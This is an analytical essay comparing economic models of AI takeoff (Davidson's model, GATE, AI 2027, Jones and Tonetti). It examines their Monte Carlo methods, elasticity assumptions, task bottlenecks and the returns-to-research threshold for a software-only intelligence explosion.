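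In Davidson's description, no draw can fall outside the range between the conservative and aggressive values. The instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, treat those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside the range and produce more extreme runs. Davidson's description accompanies the published results, so it probably applies to them.

Davidson took his distribution for the training requirement from Cotra's report and raised it by one order of magnitude, because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to build than the "transformative AI" she was forecasting. He also cut the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

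Independent draws would often combine assumptions that make little sense together, such as rapid growth in spending on software research and almost none in spending on chip research. The code therefore imposes rank correlations, which link the rank of one parameter's value to the rank of another's without changing either parameter's distribution. Davidson set a strong correlation between the growth of spending in different areas of AI, and a medium one between the training requirement and the FLOP gap. Another medium correlation means that investment tends to grow faster when the training requirement is low, because spending then starts from a lower base.

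Correlations between inputs mostly affect how often extreme results occur. If spending rates move together, more runs have all of them high or all of them low. Davidson thinks he overestimated the correlations, which would make extreme results too common. But keeping every draw inside its range makes extreme results too rare, and he does not say which error is larger.

The program also rejects and replaces any draw implying that AI in 2023 could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research, because that would contradict what people could observe at the time. Davidson judged that AI was below the 1% mark because estimates of its market were $10–100 billion, while automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. The program keeps the original training requirement when it redraws the rest, because Cotra had already adjusted her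 distribution for the same evidence and adjusting again would count it twice.

This rule lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortens the median transition from about five years to four. Allowing for the possibility that AI automates research more easily than other work shortens it by roughly one more year.

### The results

*Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, gives these percentiles. Each column has its own ranking.

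| Percentile | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can automate all of them | Years between the two | Years for GWP growth to rise from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 90th | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 12.2 |

Subtracting the median start date from the median finish date gives a transition of five years, but the median transition length is 2.9 years. The run with the median start date is usually not the one with the median finish date, and the transition lengths leave out some of the slowest runs.

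The last column is the result most directly related to economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson chose 5% growth because it is well above the recent rate, and 20% because he expected people to struggle to keep up with change at that speed. The model assumes no delay in putting AI to use, so the real rise in growth could take much longer.

AI reaches full automation before 2100 in 89% of the runs, and the fourth column gives transition lengths for only those runs. The other 11% probably include many of the slowest transitions. If all of them would have lasted more than 12.5 years, then 12.5 years would be the 80th percentile of all the runs instead of the 90th, while the median would rise only to about three and a half years. The upper end of the range therefore depends partly on the 2100 cutoff.

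The transition takes longer when Davidson counts only tasks in chip and software research, because that transition starts before AI has done much to speed up research. The median is 4.3 years, and the 10th to 90th percentile range is 1.6 to 14.6 years.

Davidson's second set of runs, with the lower training requirement, gave a range of 0.5 to 6.1 years. The dates moved much further, with the 90th percentile for full automation going from 2100 or later to 2055. Both sets used the same equations, so the difference comes entirely from Davidson's assumption about the training requirement.

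### Percentile settings in GATE

GATE has no comparable set of random runs. Its website lets users load the 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile parameter values in one step, and *GATE* describes these settings as estimates from the empirical literature. Each setting produces one path for the economy, and the 95th percentile setting generally does not give the 95th percentile of economic growth.

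The growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, for example, is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending. Suppose each of the three is normally distributed, with its 95th percentile 0.2 orders of magnitude a year above its median. Setting all three to their 95th percentiles raises the total by 0.6. But if the three are independent, the 95th percentile of the total is only about 0.35 above its median (0.2 × √3), because a high value of one usually comes with ordinary values of the others. The total would be 0.6 or more above its median in only about one run in 450. With ten such inputs, only about one run in ten million would reach the total produced by setting every input to its 95th percentile.

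Correlation between the growth rates narrows the difference. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of the total is about 0.49 above the median, and it reaches 0.6 above only if all three rates always move together. The probability of the preset's result therefore depends on correlations that GATE does not specify.

A high training requirement delays automation, while a high software ceiling speeds it up. If the 95th percentile setting contains the largest values, some of their effects cancel out. If it contains the values that speed up growth, their effects reinforce each other, but the combination is very unlikely. A parameter can also affect two results in opposite directions. A narrow FLOP gap makes the transition in Davidson's model shorter but later, so no single setting is extreme in the same way for both length and timing.

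Setting every input to its median has a similar problem. The transition in Davidson's single best-guess run is about two years longer than the median across the random runs.

The probabilities in GATE's uncertainty add-on are the beliefs of investors inside the model. The add-on still produces a single path, with no probability attached to it.

### Averages when some runs explode

Random draws cause a different problem if growth can accelerate without limit. Suppose a modeller draws a returns parameter uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Growth settles at 3% a year if the parameter is below 1, but above 1 it accelerates until it reaches a cap, which the modeller added because the equations would otherwise give infinite output.

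Half of the runs end at 3% and half at the cap. The average is 16.5% with a cap of 30%, 51.5% with a cap of 100%, and about 500% with a cap of 1,000%. Changing the cap changes the average but adds no information about the economy, and the cap may be an arbitrary number that keeps the program running.

The median avoids the cap's influence in many problems, but here it falls exactly on the boundary between steady and explosive growth. With the bottom of the range at 0.5, raising the top from 1.49 to 1.51 would move the median run from 3% growth to the cap. The useful results are that half of the runs explode, that this share depends on the range chosen for the parameter, and that the growth rate of those runs depends on the cap.

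Davidson's main results are less affected by this because they are transition times. A run in which growth explodes has a very short transition, but its length can't fall below zero. The slow runs have the most influence on the mean, which is 5.1 years, compared with a median of 2.9. An average of growth rates would be much more sensitive to the fastest runs and to whatever limits their growth.

### The AI 2027 dispute

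The AI Futures Project also draws inputs at random, but its model doesn't calculate world output. It simulates how AI takes over AI research and estimates when AI will reach particular abilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes how the method of forecasting AI from computing power developed through Cotra, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE. In an early forecast of this kind, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

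An earlier model from the same group accompanied AI 2027, a story about the near future of AI. It extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The forecasters used it to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming better than its best engineers.

The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected, among other things, to the superexponential curve in part of the forecast, where each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. titotal also objected that the starting data hardly affected the result.

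If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks that need a month of human work (167 hours).

| Time horizon at the start | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes 5 months |
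|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 1 minute | 38 months | 66 months |
| 1 second | 43 months | 96 months |

Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to one second delays the result by a year on the first curve and by four years on the second. A forecaster could draw the starting horizon from a very wide range and still get a narrow range of dates, because of the assumed curve rather than the quality of the data.

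Two of the forecasters thanked titotal, agreed to fix most of the mistakes and paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that the criticisms did not overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Eli Lifland, one of the two, had already released an updated model in June 2025, which titotal thought answered some but not most of the objections.

Other readers disagreed about how much the curve mattered. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one user of the simulation code reported setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. Another reader complained that the forecast had no error bars on the parameters that affected it most. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi thought much of the dispute was about how closely a curve has to match past data, and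 that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match.

A loose fit to the past can be reasonable if the forecaster has other grounds for expecting a change. A short record can fit several curves that later diverge widely, so a Monte Carlo forecast should also sample the type of curve, with a probability assigned to each type. Even then, the range covers only the curves the forecaster thought to include.

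### Doubt about the equations

The choice of curve is an example of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves, as opposed to parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into them. *GATE* lists the training requirement, the cost of expanding chip supply and the research wedge among its uncertain parameters, and says that testing plausible ranges for these cannot fully address the simplifications in the model's structure.

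One such simplification is the use of effective compute as a single measure of progress. The developers cite Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. With GATE's default software ceiling of 10,000 times today's efficiency, a run of 10^31 FLOP would count as at most 10^35 FLOP of effective compute. That is about 30 times less than the 10^36.5 FLOP of training required for full automation, although extra inference might make up the difference. GATE's equations do not include this limit, so random draws of its existing parameters would not reflect it.

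To allow for structural uncertainty, Davidson gave his own range of 0.3 to 20 years, which is about two thirds wider than the simulated one. He chose it by "eye-ball" adjustment, so nobody can reproduce the extra width by running the model.

Davidson also considered evidence from outside the model that points to a slower transition. AI took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best in chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason for some suspicion of a framework in which AI crosses the human range on most economic tasks in under ten years. In roughly 85% of the simulated transitions, AI gets from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in less than ten years. Davidson suggested that progress in those games was slower because researchers used older methods, investment grew more slowly, and AI was not helping with the research. He also noted that AI crossed the range of professional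 players faster, though that range is much narrower than the range of all human players. He still listed the evidence as a reason to expect a slow transition and called for more research on it.

Davidson's one-dimensional version of the model gives a much faster transition, of about 0.5 to 2 years. In this version, AI has a single level of ability and does not overtake people on some tasks long before others. Davidson thought that leaving out these differences between tasks was a serious weakness, but a modeller who gave this version some probability could combine its results with the main ones.

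For example, about 37% of transitions in the main simulation last less than two years. If a modeller gives the one-dimensional model a weight of 25%, and all of its transitions are shorter than two years, the combined share of transitions under two years is about 53%, and the median falls from 2.9 years to just under two. The weight is a judgement about which equations are closer to the truth, and sampling more parameter values in either model would not improve it.

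## How much do the tasks AI cannot do hold back growth?

Both simulations treat tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit how far output can rise, however much of the other work AI does. This limit depends on the share of tasks that AI does, f, and the substitution parameter, ρ.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose that every task starts with one unit of labour, so the total, T, is also 1. AI then does a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantity. Because ρ is negative, an infinite amount raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the CES sum. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1/(1 − f) units of labour. The sum is then (1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives:

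ceiling if people move = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

This is the same formula that Davidson uses for unlimited AI. If people stay in their old tasks, each remaining task still has one unit of labour, and the ceiling is lower:

ceiling if people stay = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

The *GATE* paper gives an example that can be checked with the second formula. With ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks raises the total, T, by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. If the displaced workers moved to other tasks, the factor would be 3.4. The paper calls the 2.25 a rise in output, but it is the rise in T, which has an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's production function. Output would rise by a factor of about 1.7 until the economy built more ordinary capital.

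The table compares the ceiling on T at GATE's default ρ of −0.65 with the ceiling when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.33.

| Share of tasks AI does | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −0.65, people stay | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.3, people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 59 | 12 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 100 | 72 | 3.6 |

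A finite amount of AI can bring the economy close to these ceilings. If AI does half of all tasks, people move to the other half, and each automated task gets ten times as much work as before, T rises 3.7-fold at GATE's default σ. With a hundred times as much work, T rises 5.2-fold, against a ceiling of 5.8. With σ at 0.3, ten times as much work already brings T within about 1% of its ceiling. Once T is that close, more chips for running the same AI add almost nothing, and further growth has to come from automating new tasks.

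### Fast growth under a finite ceiling

For a given set of automated tasks, there is a limit to how large the economy can get. Growth depends on how quickly the economy approaches that limit and how quickly the limit rises.

Suppose the automated share of tasks rises from 10% to 30%, AI does those tasks in unlimited quantity, workers move to the remaining tasks, and ordinary capital stays the same. At GATE's default ρ, output rises by about 51%, which is growth of 23% a year if the change takes two years and 4% a year if it takes ten. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 26%, or 12% a year over two years and 2.4% over ten. In this example, the speed of automation affects annual growth more than the choice between the two elasticities does.

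If ordinary capital grows in step with T, an economy at the ceiling grows at roughly the following rate:

growth = x / (1 − σ)

The automation rate x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. An economy with σ = 0.3 would need an x of about 17% to grow at 30% a year. With GATE's default σ of about 0.61, it would need an x of about 10%.

Growth could continue at 30% a year for a long time without full automation. After 12 years, the economy would be 23 times larger. People would still be doing about 11% of the tasks they did at the start with σ at 0.3, and 29% at GATE's default. If AI never learned to do those tasks, growth would then slow sharply.

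### Baumol's cost disease

The slowdown is named after the economist William Baumol, who studied the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but they would leave for other jobs if their pay did not keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and activities whose productivity barely changes take up a growing share of spending.

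The growth rate of total output is an average of the growth rates of the separate tasks, weighted by their shares of income. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, and each half starts with 50% of the income. If AI's output grows tenfold and people move to the other half, the automated half's share falls to 26% at GATE's default ρ. If AI's output grows a hundredfold, the share falls to 7%. The fastest-growing tasks therefore count for less and less in the average.

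Computing offers some evidence of this effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the large fall in its price should have raised its share. But the share can also rise when computers take over new tasks, as they may have done in the 1990s. The data date from 2024, so they don't cover the surge in data-centre spending since then.

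Charles Jones, a co-author of the growth paper by Aghion and colleagues, applies the same idea to jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. He explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their job can make the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for drivers, because AI could automate the whole job.

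### Which elasticity to use

GATE's default ρ comes from a review of US studies. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. GATE's developers took a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87 from this work, converted each end into a value of ρ, and averaged the two:

½ × ((0.45 − 1)/0.45 + (0.87 − 1)/0.87) ≈ ½ × (−1.22 − 0.15) ≈ −0.69

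The *GATE* paper gives the result as −0.65, an error that raises the ceiling with half of all tasks automated only from 5.5 to 5.8. The method of averaging matters more, since averaging the elasticities first would have given a σ of 0.66 and a ceiling of 7.7. The range of elasticities gives ceilings from 3.5 to about 200, because the exponent in the formula, 1/(1 − σ), becomes very large as σ approaches 1.

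A bigger problem is that the review measures how easily companies replace workers with capital, while ρ describes how easily one task replaces another. Suppose wages rise and a warehouse buys robots to move boxes. The data show capital replacing labour because robots now do one of the warehouse's tasks, but moving boxes has not become a substitute for managing staff.

Jones and Tonetti show that, in their model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would equal the elasticity between tasks if the set of automated tasks never changed. Because companies can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, the measured elasticity between capital and labour is higher. Estimates of it are therefore an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. If this reasoning also holds for GATE, its default elasticity between tasks makes bottlenecks too weak.

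The capital-labour estimates may themselves be too high. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They attribute the high average to three problems:

- Publication bias, which makes some results more likely to appear in print than others.
- The use of differences between countries to estimate the elasticity.
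- Leaving out the equation for how much capital companies choose to use.

Without these problems, the average is 0.3. The correction for publication bias is only part of the difference.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. If Gechert and colleagues are right, the true value should be lower by Jones and Tonetti's own argument. They also cite recent estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 for capital and labour, which, as upper bounds, would allow a σ above 0.3.

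| Source of the elasticity | σ | ρ | Ceiling on T with half of all tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | 0.67 | −0.5 | 8.0 |
| GATE's default | 0.61 | −0.65 | 5.8 |
| GATE's calculation, corrected | 0.59 | −0.69 | 5.5 |
| Low end of GATE's range from Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45 | −1.22 | 3.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | −2.33 | 2.7 |

All the ceilings in the table assume that people move to the remaining tasks. Even if no task could substitute for another, the ceiling would be 2, because twice as many people would work on each remaining task.

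GATE's use of the evidence is also inconsistent. Its Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity between capital and the labour total is 1. But the studies used to choose its ρ measure the elasticity between capital and labour, and the range that GATE's developers take from them is entirely below 1. An elasticity below 1 in that function would make ordinary capital a bottleneck too, at least until the economy built more of it.

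None of these studies measured how easily AI's work can substitute for human work. *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of automation by computer vision, suggests that this ease of substitution may change over time. In its projections, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation spreads, and the labour share falls at first and then recovers.

### Weak links in American history

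Jones and Tonetti studied US business from 1950 to 2023, along with agriculture and four smaller industries, to find out how much weak links have affected growth. In their model, companies do each task with whichever is cheaper, machines or people. Switching a task to a machine brings no immediate gain, because the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people.

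The model requires an estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over, which official statistics don't provide. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different decades. By their estimates, the automated share for US business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

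These figures are much higher than GATE's starting share of 10% because they include tractors, washing machines and everything else that replaced human work. The growth formula uses only the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, so the different starting points don't affect it.

With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% makes labour about 2.4% more productive each year. The measured increase was 2.3%, so automation accounts for all of it. Jones and Tonetti conclude that people have improved very little at the tasks they still do, while machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

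They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved at the same pace but taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain, would have disappeared. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would soon have stopped raising output, because the other tasks would have held it back.

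The history supports the weak-link view only if ChatGPT's estimates are about right. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. If the automation rate were half as high, the calculated advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The result also depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, the lost growth would be 134% of the actual growth, which would mean that everything except automation made the economy less productive.

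### What unlimited AI would add today

Jones and Tonetti also calculated the gain from doing some work in unlimited quantity today. Their formula is the same as GATE's for people who stay in their old tasks, except that it uses the work's share of GDP in place of the share of tasks:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP spent on the automated work. Statisticians measure spending, so this formula is easier to apply than one that requires a count of tasks, which nobody can make. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer if σ were 0.5 and about 0.9% richer if σ were 0.3.

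Unlimited cognitive work would matter more. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 19% (they round to 18%), because the other two thirds of the economy would limit the gain. Their formula assumes that displaced workers don't take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, output would rise by about 48% under the same production function.

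GATE's equation can be used for the same case, in which AI does half of all labour tasks in unlimited quantity and the amount of capital stays the same:

| Increase in output | People stay in their old tasks | People move |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's equation with its default ρ | 100% | 214% |
| GATE's equation with σ = 0.3 | 21% | 90% |
| Jones and Tonetti's equation with σ = 0.3 | 19% | 48% |

When people stay, the choice of elasticity explains nearly all the difference between the two models. When they move, GATE's assumption about capital also matters. Extra labour is more useful in GATE because it can make up for a shortage of machines more easily.

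These are one-time gains in the level of output, but a 48% increase over three years would still mean growth of about 14% a year during that period. The whole gain would arrive that quickly only if the rollout were extraordinarily fast.

### Simulating the weak links

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti added a research sector to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They ran the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, machines in the whole economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points.

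If the historical pattern continues, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. With the faster machines, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite shortly before 2060 if machines could eventually do every task.

Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last few tasks. In one version, people always do 3% of all tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at them. In another, machines take over everything and growth explodes. Yet with the historical pattern, the two versions are indistinguishable for 75 years, because growth over that period depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that can be automated.

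Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop from output to research and back reinforces itself. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. They give this approximation:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at each task + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

With σ at 0.3, the historical pattern gives Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) / 3%, or about 1. The more exact figure is 0.95, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, although the economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate. Using the computer industry's pace instead gives a Φ of about 2.

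The approximation is very sensitive to σ. If the automation rate stays at 1.7%, Φ passes 1 when σ is about 0.32, just above the value that Jones and Tonetti chose. With GATE's σ of 0.61, Φ would be about 1.6, so even the historical rate of automation would eventually produce explosive growth. A full recalculation would also change some of the other inputs, so the threshold is approximate. The weak-link model therefore gives strong reason to expect a slow acceleration, but much weaker reason to rule out an eventual explosion.

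The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that income in 2060 would be 19% above the constant-growth path. In March they cut this to 13%, and Jones's slides from May give slightly higher figures than the March draft. For machines that improve like computers, the projected growth rate for 2040 rose from about 10% in March to 13% in the later version. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives the elasticity in that version as 0.2. A lower elasticity should slow growth, so other inputs must have changed as well.

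### Replies to the weak-link argument

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Jones accepts that AI is improving quickly, but he argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the "vast majority" of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarizes Jones's essay, puts the delay at a decade or two.

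Bayesian Investor objects that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may do for decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Bottlenecks such as energy would remain, but they would not depend on the number of workers. On this view, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040.

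If machines could do every task, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce explosive growth, so the disagreement is mostly about when robots will be good enough. Bayesian Investor's date depends on AI progressing as rapidly in physical work as it has in cognitive work, and on robot hardware needing only ordinary engineering. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because developers are still working on them more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race.

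Bayesian Investor also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity, but the growth formula suggests that the automation rate matters at least as much. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, σ would have to be about 0.94, well above every estimate in the table, for growth to reach 30%.

Potlogea and Ho think Baumol effects are overrated, because growth usually accelerated in GATE even with a lower ρ. They also warn that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may just be forcing the model to give the expected answer.

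That warning about new obstacles doesn't apply to a lower elasticity, because GATE already contains ρ and the value implied by Gechert and colleagues is well inside the range that users can choose. GATE can also grow quickly despite strong bottlenecks because its planner buys so much compute that the share of automated tasks rises within a few years. The robustness that Potlogea and Ho found results partly from that speed, so it is not evidence that bottlenecks would be weak if automation took decades.

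Better evidence on the automation rate would help settle this. Growth of 30% would require the rate to rise from Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% a year to between 10% and 17%, depending on the elasticity. Their estimates would not show such a rise if it were recent, because they asked ChatGPT about one year in each decade, and the last year in their published instructions was 2017.

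## Can AI speed up its own improvement, or do compute and human researchers limit it?

Jones and Tonetti's automation rate comes from decades in which people did nearly all the research, so AI that does research on AI could raise it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems expand the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Chip design has long had a similar but weaker loop, because better chips run better design software. Researchers disagree most about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which the loop needs better algorithms but no new chips.

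### The threshold

The threshold comes from the research equation that both models use, where S is the efficiency of AI software and I is research input:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many digital researchers, so I rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of I gives:

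growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than φ and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to R&D are λ/φ, so the threshold is 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, and leaves out the slowdown that GATE adds near its software ceiling. Returns of 0.8 and 5 are the lowest and highest that Davidson tested.

| Returns (λ/φ) | λ | φ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Years to improve 10,000-fold |
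|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 20% shorter | 4.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 5% shorter | 9.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | the same | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7% longer | 21 |
| 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 13% longer | 32 |

Returns just above 1 accelerate progress only mildly, and a very fast burst is still possible when returns are just below 1. If automation suddenly gave a laboratory 1,000 times as much research input, a λ of 0.4 would make progress about 16 times faster. Even with returns of 0.8, software would then improve 10,000-fold in about 16 months, though the pace would fall throughout. This assumes that the digital researchers have enough compute for their experiments.

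### A chess program and a discount for money

The evidence for software returns comes mainly from a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who found returns of around 1.25 in several areas, including computer vision and computer chess. Their best data for estimating λ, by far, came from Stockfish, a chess program, and gave a value of about 0.4. *GATE* divides λ by the returns to get φ = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32.

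For chips, GATE uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2, based on graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. It again takes λ from the chess program Stockfish, so φ is 0.4/5.2, or about 0.077. How much a bigger budget speeds up chip design in the model therefore depends on work on chess software. The developers describe this link as weak, but they had no better source.

Both estimates measure research input as labour, while GATE's equation uses money. GATE's developers assume that 1% more money buys only about 0.35% more research labour, so they multiply λ by 0.35 and get 0.14. Because they leave φ unchanged, this lowers the returns to research spending to 0.44 for software and 1.8 for chips. Counting both chips and software and ignoring their ceilings, doubling research spending would eventually make computation about 87 times cheaper without the conversion, but less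 than five times cheaper with it.

Discounting research spending makes sense while people do the research, because a bigger budget partly pays for higher salaries. It makes less sense once AI does the research, since extra money then buys chips, and GATE already includes a separate cost for expanding the chip supply quickly. The developers acknowledge that a lower λ gives more conservative results and that spending becomes a better measure of research input as AI takes over. But λ stays at 0.14 throughout the simulation, so the discount still applies after AI has replaced all human researchers.

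### Compute or researchers

A digital researcher also needs compute to test ideas. If experiments and researchers are complements, a fixed stock of chips limits progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold changes with σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour. In the notation above, a software-only explosion requires:

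| Elasticity (σ) | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > φ |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > φ, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | φ < 0 |

With GATE's software values before the money discount, the middle condition holds only if compute's weight is below 20%. The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weights, unlimited digital researchers would only double the effective research input. At a λ of 0.4, that doubling would make progress about 1.3 times faster, compared with 16 times in the earlier example.

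To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, compute and staff are good substitutes.

On this measure, the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the largest AI models also grew during this period, and researchers may need experiments close to the size of those models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can run. Each unit of computation became cheaper, but a full-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. In this version the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean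 that researchers and large experiments are perfect complements.

The second result seems more relevant to frontier research and has some statistical support. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The first result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowered σ to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

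The data can't settle the matter, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later estimate puts experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

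Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many tests. This one-time gain doesn't change the conditions in the table, but a steady improvement in AI's ability to learn from small tests could.

### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

The simple threshold assumes that AI already does all the research. Tom Cunningham and colleagues extend it to the present, when people and AI work together, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. (Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.) Progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff if:

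(λ/φ) × a × b > 1

Here b is the percentage by which AI's capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%, and a is the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%. If AI does all the research and better software only allows more copies of the AI to run, a × b equals 1 and the condition becomes λ/φ > 1. The value of a is lower while people still do much of the research.

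To quantify this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Ho and colleagues built from many tests. They estimate returns to R&D of 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In their data, doubling effective compute raises the index by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles, so each one-point gain in the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

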